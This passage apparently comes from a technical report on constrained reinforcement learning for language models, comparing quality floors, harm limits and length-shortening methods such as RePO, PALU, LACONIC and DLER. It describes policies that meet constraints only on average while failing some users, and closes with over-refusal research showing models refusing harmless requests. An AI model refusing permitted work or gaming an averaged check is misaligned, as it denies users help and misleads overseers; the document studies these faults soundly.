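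Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with full answers of 400 tokens, and half are hard, with full answers of 1,400 tokens. Stubs take 200 tokens, and everything else is as in the running example. With an average floor of 0.85, the multiplier settles at about 20. The policy gives full answers to 99% of easy prompts but only 51% of hard ones, so quality is almost 1.0 on easy prompts and 0.70 on hard ones. Holding quality at 0.85 on each kind of prompt would take separate multipliers, 7 for easy prompts and 24 for hard ones, and would raise mean length from about 600 tokens to 725. The average floor uses fewer tokens because it lets the policy give stubs more often to people with hard questions.

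*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can satisfy every constraint on average even though no region of the data satisfies them all. For example, if half of the responses score 1.0 for accuracy and 0.6 for completeness, and the other half score the reverse, both averages meet a floor of 0.80 but no response meets it on both. A rubric can also let a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another within a single response.

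### Counting only the shortfalls

A simple way to expose compensation is to ignore any surplus above the floor. The mean shortfall is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\; \tau - \bar q(x))\big]$$

Of the 100 prompts, the ten bad ones each fall short by 0.70 and the other 90 count as zero, so the mean shortfall is 0.07. Extra quality on the 90 good prompts cannot reduce it.

Developers can also calculate the shortfall for each response before averaging, which is stricter. The policy that gives stubs a quarter of the time has no shortfall at the prompt level, but each stub is 0.45 below the floor, so the mean shortfall over responses is about 0.11.

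### Rectified Policy Optimization

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) applies this idea to harm. Peng and colleagues released the first version of their paper in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They give an example with two responses, one with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies an average limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. RePO replaces each cost C with the rectified cost max(C, 0), so the costs become 0 and 5 and the average becomes 2.5. The constraint is now

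$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] = 0$$

In their abstract, Peng and colleagues describe the constraint as applying to every prompt, but their formal definition covers every response. The definition requires an average of non-negative numbers to be zero, which is possible only if all of them are zero. Safe RLHF started from this kind of per-response constraint and then relaxed it.

In each training step, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, and RePO splits the batch according to whether each response's cost is above zero. Safe responses count only for their helpfulness. Unsafe ones count for helpfulness and harm together, with harm weighted by λ. The weight then changes according to

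$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta \cdot \text{mean of } \max(C,0),\;\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

where η is a step size. The weight never falls, because the mean can't be negative.

Splitting the batch also removes a reason for needless refusals. In the earlier frozen-program example, a high λ made Safe RLHF favor the refusal because its cost was even lower than the useful answer's. Both responses are safe, so RePO compares them only on helpfulness and favors the useful answer at any λ. This works only if the cost model gets the sign right. If it gave the useful answer a cost of 1, RePO would penalize that answer.

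Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They compared the results with those of Safe RLHF:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
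| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show compensation in real models. Both average costs are far below zero, but the same cost model rates 9% and 23% of the responses as unsafe. Another experiment used prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF brought little improvement. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few under RePO.

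RePO probably reduces compensation, but the size of its advantage is less certain. The cost model that guided training also produced the scores in two of the columns. GPT-4o, which mostly judged responses to other prompts, ranked the methods in the same order but found far more unsafe responses. The researchers treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but their Llama run with RePO used a policy learning rate 2.5 times as high as their Safe RLHF run, and for Alpaca they used the published Safe RLHF model instead of training their own. The test prompts also came from safety datasets, so the results provide little evidence about refusals of ordinary requests.

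### Turning RePO into a floor on helpfulness

Peng and colleagues tested RePO only with limits on harm, so its use for a quality floor is an inference. The natural translation would replace max(C, 0) with max(0, τ − q). When the goal is to shorten responses, training would then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-c(y) - \lambda \max(0,\; \tau - q(x,y))\big]$$

with the usual KL penalty. A response above the floor would face only the pressure to be short, and a response below it would also pay for its shortfall.

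In the running example with a floor of 0.85, the full answer would lose 8 for its length, and the stub would lose 2 for its length plus 0.45λ for its shortfall. The full answer would score higher once λ passed 13.3. With an average floor, λ would settle near that value and a quarter of responses would be stubs, but the rectified version would keep raising λ as long as any stubs appeared. At λ = 40, only about one response in 400 would be a stub, and mean length would be close to 800 tokens instead of 650.

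A rectified floor would also be more sensitive to errors in the quality score. With an average floor, scores that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. A rectified floor would count every good answer that the reward model wrongly scores below τ, and overly high scores on other answers would not offset these errors.

### When some prompts cannot reach the floor

Some questions have no good answer within the model's ability, and then no policy can meet a strict floor.

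A rectified floor violates Slater's condition even when every prompt can reach it, because the mean shortfall can't go below zero and so no policy can meet the constraint with room to spare. Peng and colleagues note this and describe their λ as a penalty that never decreases rather than a true Lagrange multiplier. With a KL penalty, a stub always keeps some small probability, so λ keeps rising, though more and more slowly. If one prompt in 100 can't get above 0.60 and the floor is 0.85, λ rises by at least 0.1 per round at a step size of 40. After 1,000 rounds, it would be at least 100 for every prompt, including those that can reach the floor. Peng and colleagues avoided runaway growth by capping λ at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama.

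Separate multipliers would keep an impossible prompt from affecting the weights on the others. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) gave each training example its own loss limit and multiplier. Across image classification, age prediction and preference training for language models, this produced fewer very bad results with only a marginal effect on average performance. But the multiplier for an impossible example grows indefinitely, and the researchers found that mislabelled examples tended to have large multipliers. In a reasoning model, the prompts with the most weight could therefore be the ones with a wrong answer key. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on controlling physical systems, describes the same limiting behaviour. When a state has no feasible solution, the multiplier method recovers the paper's intended objective only as the multiplier goes to infinity.

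Ramirez and colleagues solve the problem by letting each example miss its limit with a penalty. If the penalty for missing by u is (a/2)u², the multiplier settles at au. With a = 40, the multiplier for a prompt stuck 0.25 below its floor would settle at 10. Boero and colleagues show that capping each multiplier instead amounts to a fixed penalty per unit of violation, which tends to relax a few difficult constraints and leave the rest intact. That suits a quality floor well if only a few prompts cannot meet it.

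*Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects per-response enforcement as brittle, arguing that training would focus on the worst violation. This criticism applies most to methods that focus on the single worst response. RePO averages its rectified costs over a batch, so one extreme response has less influence.

### Noise in per-prompt estimates

Training sees only a few rollouts for each prompt. Suppose a prompt has a true pass rate of exactly 0.80, and the developers check it with eight rollouts. Seven passes give an observed rate of 0.875, and six give 0.75, so the prompt meets a floor of 0.80 only if at least seven rollouts pass. The probability of that is

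$$0.8^8 + 8 \times 0.8^7 \times 0.2 \approx 0.168 + 0.336 = 0.503$$

The prompt therefore appears to fail about half of the time, although it meets the floor exactly. Prompts with other pass rates are easier to classify, but errors are still common:

| True pass rate | Chance that eight rollouts show a rate below 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89% |
| 0.70 | 74% |
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 19% |

Sampling noise matters for any method with a threshold on each question, such as the 80% rule that Gao and colleagues use to shorten reasoning. It also distorts the mean shortfall. If every prompt had a true pass rate of 0.80, the true shortfall would be zero, but the measured mean with eight rollouts per prompt would be about 0.06. That is almost as high as the 0.07 for the model that failed completely on ten prompts, so with only eight rollouts, noise can look like compensation.

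With 64 rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.90 would appear to fail only about 1% of the time, and the false shortfall would drop to about 0.02. A prompt at exactly 0.80 would still appear to fail about half the time. Such prompts may be common, because length pressure pushes quality down towards the floor. Developers can reduce the effect by acting only on clear failures, such as four or fewer passes out of eight, or by averaging each prompt's results over several visits. Averaging doesn't help if training visits each prompt only once, as in the RePO runs.

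Group floors are much less noisy than per-prompt floors. With eight rollouts per prompt and a pass rate of 0.80, the standard error of the measured pass rate is about 0.014 for a group of 100 prompts, compared with 0.14 for a single prompt.

### Comparing whole distributions

Developers can limit how bad the worst responses are without setting a floor for every prompt. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares all of the trained model's costs with those of a reference model. If both sets are sorted from lowest to highest, the trained model dominates when its cost is no higher than the reference model's at every position.

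RAD trains on a looser constraint. It adds up the improvements over the reference model and requires a total of at least κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u)\big)\,du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here Q(u) is the cost at position u in the sorted list, and w(u) is a weight. Giving all the weight to the highest tenth of costs turns the constraint into a tail limit.

The looser constraint ignores positions where the trained model is worse, so a model can pass even if its worst responses become much more harmful. Suppose that with equal weights, costs fall by 12 across the best 90% of responses and rise by 50 in the worst 10%. The constraint counts only the improvement of 10.8, which exceeds the κ of 10 used in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such reversals vanish. They report that reversals typically approach zero near convergence,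 but developers should check this after training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, three times with each of seven weightings. With all the weight on the worst tenth, 97% of responses were safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. This tail-weighted version had a higher average cost and lower helpfulness than Safe RLHF, which is a reasonable trade-off if rare failures matter most. Other weightings did less well. For example, equal weights gave 92% safe responses, with large differences between runs. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the tail-weighted version better than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and worse in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The win rates varied by about seven points between runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

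Developers could set a quality floor by requiring the lowest tenth of quality scores to be at least as good as the reference model's. This needs no estimate for each prompt, but RAD pools the responses to all prompts, so it doesn't track which users get the bad ones. If training fixed ten failing prompts and broke ten others, the distribution of scores could stay the same.

### Enforcing a constraint while the model writes

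A constraint can also apply to each response as the model produces it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with InferenceGuard, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. InferenceGuard gives each response a harm budget of 10 and subtracts every token's harm score from it. It samples several continuations a block at a time and keeps the best ones. A small network predicts whether each partial response will finish within the budget, and the method heavily penalizes those likely to exceed it.

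In theory, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy can do so at finite cost. The working system only approximates that policy because it uses a finite number of samples and a learned predictor. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget starting from Alpaca-7B, and 100% starting from Beaver-v3, which was already safe.

Ji and colleagues also tested search methods that used a multiplier. Some had a reasonable average harm score but still exceeded the limit on individual responses, and were too cautious on responses that were already safe. Another method, ARGS, stayed safe mainly by giving very short answers, which scored poorly for helpfulness. A per-response limit on harm can therefore reduce helpfulness, which a quality floor is meant to prevent.

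InferenceGuard doesn't carry over directly to quality. Harm scores can only accumulate, so a response that has exceeded its budget can't recover, but an incomplete answer may become complete in its last sentence. Developers would have to check the finished response and, if it fell short, try again or pass the prompt to a stronger model. The extra attempts use more tokens, so this approach makes most sense when few responses fail. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) supports the idea of stopping at "good enough". Its method maximises one score while keeping others above thresholds, which it estimates from how often GPT-4 prefers the responses.

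### Floors relative to the reference model

Developers who want to shorten an existing model's answers may care mainly about not making any of them worse. They can give each prompt its own floor:

$$\bar q_\pi(x) \;\ge\; \bar q_{\text{ref}}(x) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x$$

The reference model meets all of these floors. If ε is above zero, it exceeds them, which keeps a rectified penalty from growing without bound.

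A relative floor, however, lets existing failures persist. If the reference model already scored 0.10 on the ten bad prompts, the trained model could stay there or get slightly worse. If the reference model had scored 0.75 on them, a drop to 0.10 would violate the floor. Adding an average or group floor can encourage improvement without requiring it on every prompt.

The reference model's quality is also an estimate. If its true pass rate on a prompt is 0.80, it will pass all eight rollouts about 17% of the time, which would set that prompt's floor far too high. Developers can take more samples from the reference model because they only need to do so once, before training.

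### Which version fits which use

For a general assistant, group floors are a sensible default. They protect people who use a particular language or ask about a particular subject, and the estimates are reliable if each group has enough prompts. An average floor is enough only when the prompts are similar or a bad answer does the user little harm.

Relative per-prompt floors suit a model that already works well and only needs to give shorter answers or become cheaper to run. They work best when each prompt appears several times in training and a cap or slack keeps noisy estimates from dominating. Tail limits make more sense when rare bad answers cause most of the harm, as in medical advice. Developers should combine tail limits with group floors so that the bad answers don't all go to the same users.

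Per-response constraints are appropriate when a reliable check exists and the system has an acceptable fallback if the check fails. For example, a coding tool can run the tests and, if they fail, report that it found no solution. A strict penalty like RePO's is easier to justify for harm, where the model can usually refuse, than for helpfulness, where most of the penalty could come from questions the model can't answer.

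## Shortening answers without losing accuracy or completeness

A length penalty starts to reduce accuracy once the penalty for a better attempt's extra tokens exceeds the reward for the accuracy they add. Suppose a careful attempt at a problem takes 4,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a quick one takes 1,000 tokens and is right 50% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the penalty is p points per 1,000 tokens. The careful attempt scores 0.8 − 4p on average and the quick one 0.5 − p, so training favors the quick attempt once p passes 0.1. Developers who compare individual responses at that point will see nothing wrong, because a long correct answer still scores about 0.6 and a short wrong one about −0.1. A short wrong answer outscores a long correct one only when p is above 0.33.

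Gao and colleagues compared a dozen ways of shortening the reasoning of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. ShorterBetter, a method that penalises long outputs, cut mean length by more than three-quarters, but accuracy across five benchmarks fell from 48.6% to 41.1%. An unusually large share of the resulting responses had fewer than 320 tokens.

Length limits also change which problems a model learns from. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained reasoning models with plain truncation, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per problem, nearly half of the problems had no rewarded rollout at the start of training, so they gave GRPO no training signal. The remaining problems were mostly ones the model could already solve in few tokens.

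### Answers can shrink without a length penalty

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, describe a model whose answers became too short although its reward had no length term. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, which reads images and text, on about 21,000 questions, from geometry problems to questions about documents. A program checked the answers where it could, and a reward model scored the rest. The accuracy reward rose during training, but responses grew steadily shorter and many became incomplete. They plot the drop in length but don't report how many answers were incomplete.

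Their remedy penalises wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in their group. If the shortest correct answer has 200 tokens, a wrong answer of 120 tokens is penalised for the missing 80, up to a maximum, and a wrong answer of 300 tokens gets no penalty. This stopped the decline in length. Accuracy rose on two of five benchmarks and fell on the other three, which left the average at 43.1%. None of the benchmarks measured completeness, so we don't know whether the longer answers were more complete.

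Responses can drift similarly on requests unlike the training problems. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained only with an answer checker wrote 434 to 440 tokens per response on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, compared with 668 for the base model. Their responses to mathematics problems stayed close to the original length. Some of the lost text may have been padding, but developers who train on checkable answers should watch the length and quality of other answers, even if they never penalise length.

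### PALU and the floor on each question

PALU, short for performance-aware length updating, is the method that Gao and colleagues propose. It gives each question q its own token budget L and tries to make that budget as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta,\,L>0} \; L \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\theta, L, q) \ge C$$

Here R is the pass rate of a model with parameters θ when generation stops at L tokens, and C is the threshold. This is a per-prompt floor. With a multiplier, the problem becomes

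$$\min_{\theta,\,L>0}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; L + \lambda\,\big(C - R(\theta,L,q)\big)$$

An exact method would update λ in the usual way and change the budget according to

$$L_{\text{new}} = L - \eta\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial L}\right)$$

so the budget shrinks only while the saved tokens are worth more than the lost accuracy. These updates are hard to carry out in practice, and PALU approximates them in three ways.

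Measuring the current pass rate would require extra rollouts, so PALU reuses the results from the last time the question came up in training. The model has usually improved since then, so the old rate tends to be too low, which makes PALU cut the budget more conservatively.

PALU treats λ as either close to zero or very large, so a question's budget either shrinks by one step or returns to the maximum. This avoids the careful tuning and many updates that adjusting λ gradually would take.

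The slope of the pass rate with respect to the budget is also unavailable, because a right-or-wrong reward has no usable derivative. PALU estimates a suitable step from the lengths of the correct responses. In the main experiment, the step is the gap between the longest correct response and the median one:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} L - (\text{longest} - \text{median}) & \text{if } R \ge C \\ L_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

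The budget drops quickly when correct responses vary widely in length and slowly when they are all about equally long. Wide variation suggests that the model can probably answer correctly with a much smaller budget.

The table below shows invented numbers for one question over six rounds of eight rollouts each. The floor is 0.8, so at least seven of the eight rollouts must be correct.

| Round | Budget | Correct rollouts | Longest correct | Median correct | Next budget |
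|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 7 | 12,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 7 | 6,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5 | 4,900 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 8 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| 6 | 13,500 | 8 | 6,500 | 4,000 | 11,000 |

In round 4, three responses run out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the question misses the floor and its budget returns to 16,000. The responses in round 5 are still much shorter than in round 1 because the model has learned shorter solutions. The budget now falls in small steps, and at this rate it won't cut off any correct answers again until round 9. One failed check therefore removes the length pressure on this question for several rounds. Some of these resets will be unnecessary because pass rates from eight rollouts are noisy, but their main downside is longer answers.

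A question keeps the full budget throughout if the model never solves it at least 80% of the time. PALU therefore doesn't push the model to be brief where it struggles, beyond the general limit of 16,000 tokens. Resetting the budget gives the model more room, but ordinary GRPO training still has to raise the pass rate to recover any lost accuracy.

### What PALU achieved

Gao and colleagues set C to 0.8 and the starting budget to 16,000 tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 12,000 mathematics problems after removing those that were too easy or too hard. They went through the set 20 times.

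| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.1% | 85.3% | 5,534 | 1,502 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 40.0% | 16,590 | 7,132 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.7% | 81.8% | 10,615 | 3,174 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.5% | 49.5% | 11,587 | 3,958 |
| Minerva | 26.0% | 24.2% | 7,076 | 1,922 |
| Average | 48.6% | 56.2% | 10,280 | 3,537 |

The 15% improvement in the abstract is a relative gain. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points, some of which may come from the extra training. Accuracy on Minerva fell by 1.8 points. The floor applied to the training questions, so it could not prevent a loss on a different test. Gao and colleagues don't claim that PALU's concise reasoning carries over to other domains.

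Early in training, accuracy rose while responses became shorter, which suggests that most of the removed text was redundant. Later, shorter responses tended to be less accurate. The choice of floor probably matters most in this later phase, when little padding is left.

The researchers also trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 5,120 problems from mathematics, science and logic. For these models they used a smaller step, the gap between the longest correct response and the 80th percentile. For the 7B and 14B models, the paper gives smoothed training curves instead of a table of final scores. It reports that PALU made responses shorter and more accurate at every size. Two methods with a fixed target of 8,000 tokens also improved accuracy but barely shortened the 1.5B model's science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens when training began.

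### LACONIC protects brevity instead

LACONIC maximises the task reward while keeping mean length within a budget B. Each response of length L earns

$$r - \lambda \max\!\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\; 0\right)$$

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses within the budget pay nothing. The multiplier responds to mean length, and at λ = 0 training is the same as ordinary GRPO.

The researchers also tested a length penalty that could fall below zero, which rewarded responses for getting shorter even when they were already within the budget. Response length collapsed early in training, and the reward fell sharply. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, this version finished with 47.4% accuracy and 3,281 tokens per response, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 for the standard version.

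LACONIC also caps λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum response length, so that a short wrong answer can't outscore a long correct one. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. Training can still lower the pass rate under this cap. In the example at the start of this section, the careful attempt would earn 0.8 − λ on average and the quick one 0.5, so training would favor the quick attempt once λ passed 0.3.

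The paper proves that an idealised version of LACONIC comes within B/L_max of the highest reward possible under the budget. With the same settings, that allows a shortfall of 50 percentage points, so it says little about accuracy. The paper describes the bound as conservative, and the measured losses were indeed far smaller. The researchers trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the small DeepSeek model with additional mathematics training, under four budgets:

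| Budget | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 38.8% | 5,176 |
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 34.8% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 31.2% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 29.6% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 28.1% | 1,643 |

Halving the number of tokens while losing less than a point of average accuracy is worthwhile for many uses. But accuracy fell with every cut in the budget, and it fell most on the hardest problems. At a budget of 1,000, the model lost 10.6 points on AIME and only 2.2 on the easier MATH problems. The multiplier can't correct for such a loss, because it is adjusted based on length. On the benchmarks, every model also exceeded its training budget on average.

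The penalty may not be the main cause of the AIME losses. Training cut off every response at 4,000 tokens, and ordinary GRPO with the same cutoff also lowered AIME accuracy, to 29.6%. LACONIC with a 2,000-token budget lost less accuracy than GRPO did.

LACONIC also trained the model that Gao and colleagues used. On the four benchmarks that the two papers share, PALU raised average accuracy by 4.7 points with about 3,600 tokens per response, while LACONIC lowered it by 2.1 points with about 2,900. These results are consistent with what each method protects, but the comparison isn't fair because PALU trained for much longer and started with a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

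### The case for better optimisation

Liu and colleagues argue that shortening answers reduces accuracy because of poor optimisation, and that even plain truncation works once training handles it properly. Their method, DLER, keeps the 4,000-token limit and makes three changes to GRPO.

- Truncation makes rewards noisier, which distorts GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. DLER divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This alone raised AIME accuracy by about 3% at roughly the same length.
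- GRPO limits how much one update can raise the probability of a token. The limit often blocks updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which a model begins a new line of reasoning. DLER raises it so that the model keeps exploring different solutions.
- DLER discards problems on which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and samples others until the batch is full. Without this step, the model settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of what the limit allowed.

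The results are strong. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks for both models:

| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.7% | 56.7% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| 7B | 68.0% | 69.7% | 7,747 | 2,405 |

Liu and colleagues then combined their recipe with more elaborate length penalties. The combinations balanced accuracy and length differently, but none was better on both. So a developer still has to choose a balance, and setting a floor is one way to do that.

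DLER and PALU started from the same 1.5B model. On AIME 2024, PALU reached 40.0% accuracy with 7,132 tokens, and DLER reached 34.4% with half as many. The test has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gap is fewer than two problems. PALU's longer answers on AIME fit its rule of not shortening answers to hard questions. On MATH, DLER was slightly more accurate at about the same length.

The recipe did less well on an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that was already strong at mathematics. With a 6,000-token limit, its responses became 55% shorter, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which may have been too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. AIME accuracy rose to 66.7%, and responses were still 46% shorter than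 the original model's. DLER has no rule that responds to falling accuracy during training, so the researchers had to find and fix the problem afterwards.

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses after training with truncation. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that benefits from very long reasoning, with ordinary GRPO and an 8,000-token limit. On AIME, the trained model scored 42 points above the original with that same limit, but 25 points below it with a 64,000-token limit, because only the original model kept improving with more tokens. All 18 of their runs, across three model families, showed this reversal. Making a trained model continue reasoning did not restore the lost accuracy, so it had not merely learned to stop early.

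These runs used ordinary GRPO, so they don't refute DLER. The researchers tested changes to the training objective one at a time, not in DLER's combination, and most recovered little of the loss. The models also differed. The 7B model in DLER wrote three times as many reasoning steps on AIME when it was wrong as when it was right, so much of what truncation removed was probably useless. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 34% at 16,000 tokens to 79% at 64,000. Truncation may therefore do more harm to models that reason well at length.

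The losses were smaller when fewer training responses hit the limit. After training on easier problems, the model was only 7 points below the original at 64,000 tokens. This indirectly supports PALU, which tightens a question's budget only after the model has solved it reliably. Developers should also check accuracy at the largest token limit they will offer users, because a model that passes at 8,000 tokens may be far worse than the original at 64,000.

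### Penalties that depend on accuracy

Some methods penalize length only when an answer is correct. Like the gate discussed earlier, this can still favor quick attempts that are right less often. In the example at the start of this section, training would favor the quick attempt once p exceeded 0.11, compared with 0.10 when every answer is penalized for length.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful method from *Think Dense, Not Long*. The method compares the lengths of correct responses only with one another and scales the pressure to be brief by the group's pass rate. A question with a 25% pass rate therefore gets a quarter of the pressure applied to a question the model always solves.

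The comparison by Gao and colleagues suggests that length penalties preserve accuracy better when they adjust for question difficulty. ALP, which adjusts for each question's difficulty, and the Kimi 1.5 penalty, which depends on length alone, both reduced mean length to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy was 53.4% with ALP and 35.0% with the Kimi penalty. The methods also differ in other ways, so the difficulty adjustment may not explain the whole gap.

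A method can also tighten the length limit when accuracy is high and relax it when accuracy drops. PALU does this for each question, and Liu and colleagues tested a simpler version. After the main DLER training, they lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions with a pass rate above 50% and kept it at 4,000 for the rest. The 7B model's responses became another 10% shorter. Its AIME accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and its scores on the other four benchmarks changed by less than a point.

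### Answers that an answer key can't judge

Most of these experiments use problems with one checkable answer, so accuracy can hold while explanations, caveats or relevant cases disappear. In one sample output from the PALU paper, the task was to find the first prime number after 200. The original model tried to divide 211 by every prime up to 13, then wrote out the checks in its solution. The PALU model wrote that 211 is prime because only 1 and itself divide it, which restates the definition, and its final solution was a single sentence. Both answers are correct, but only the longer one shows why 211 is prime. This is one example, chosen to illustrate concise reasoning, so it doesn't show how often explanations disappear.

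Open-ended requests are harder to handle because no response is simply correct. A reward model gives responses graded scores, which often differ only slightly within a group. Suppose a response has a quality score of 0.74 in a group with a mean of 0.72, so training should make it more likely. If bonuses for shorter responses raise the group's mean reward to 0.77, this response falls below the mean and training makes it less likely, although its own score hasn't changed. Weng and colleagues applied an existing method, GR³, to stored responses and found that such reversals affected 11.7% of them with graded scores and 0.3% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

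QGLAS uses quality alone to determine which responses to reinforce. It then adds a bonus to responses that are above average in quality and shorter than the other above-average responses. The bonus is larger when the above-average responses have similar scores, because choosing the shorter one then sacrifices little quality.

They trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts and compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, a method from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano technical report. All three methods made responses 32% to 34% shorter than training for quality alone did. The next table shows what share of the quality gain from quality-only training each method kept, averaged over three benchmarks.

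| Method | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GR³ | 75.5% | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 74.9% | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 102.0% | 98.4% |

GRLC is evidence that at least one developer has protected quality while shortening a released model's responses. According to Weng and colleagues, it adjusts rewards based on each response's length relative to its group and makes conciseness bonuses depend on quality. This quality condition applies to individual responses, so it doesn't by itself keep average quality above a set level. QGLAS doesn't either, because a response can be better than the rest of its group and still be poor.

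The results also don't show whether the answers stayed complete. The token counts include the model's private reasoning as well as the text that users read, so shorter reasoning may account for much of the reduction. GPT-4.1 judged the responses on benchmarks that needed a judge, and its overall preference might not reflect an omitted caveat.

The averages also don't show a large loss on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 53.0% before training, 40.1% after training for quality alone and 39.0% with QGLAS, so most of the drop came from the quality reward rather than length control. A method can therefore keep nearly all of the average gain and still produce a model that follows instructions much less reliably than the original. Both trained versions would have failed a separate floor on instruction following set relative to the starting model.

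## Reducing harm without needless refusal

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, a fault called over-refusal, because refusals are short, easy to learn and rated harmless on almost any prompt. Suppose a training set has 100 prompts that look risky, but only 95 are harmful. One of the five harmless prompts comes from a driver who asks how to kill the engine if the start button stops responding. If each correct decision earns a point, a model that refuses everything earns 95, while a model that answers all five harmless prompts but also helps with six harmful ones earns 94. Training on this score therefore favors the model that refuses every prompt, including the driver's.

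Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* that adding refusal examples generally makes models more resistant to malicious requests but often leads them to reject harmless requests that contain sensitive terms.

### Measuring over-refusal

The first benchmark for over-refusal was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories and a harder subset of about 1,000. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated.

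The models still differ on harder questions. Jordan also wrote 60 questions that ask for an opinion on which real institution of some kind deserves a particular criticism. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 58.8% of the time, Opus 5 29.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once. Some people would also think a model is right not to accuse a named institution on request.

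Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on biology in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, each asking for the same protein-design task with a benign, a borderline or a dual-use target (one useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Refusal rates over all 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also calculated Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The J of Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use prompts, so it probably refused more harmless ones.

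Some of these refusals may not come from the model. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals in RefusalBench had the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the company's access system rather than to the model's weights. Developers should count blocks by a separate filter apart from the model's own refusals, because a helpfulness floor in training can't change them.

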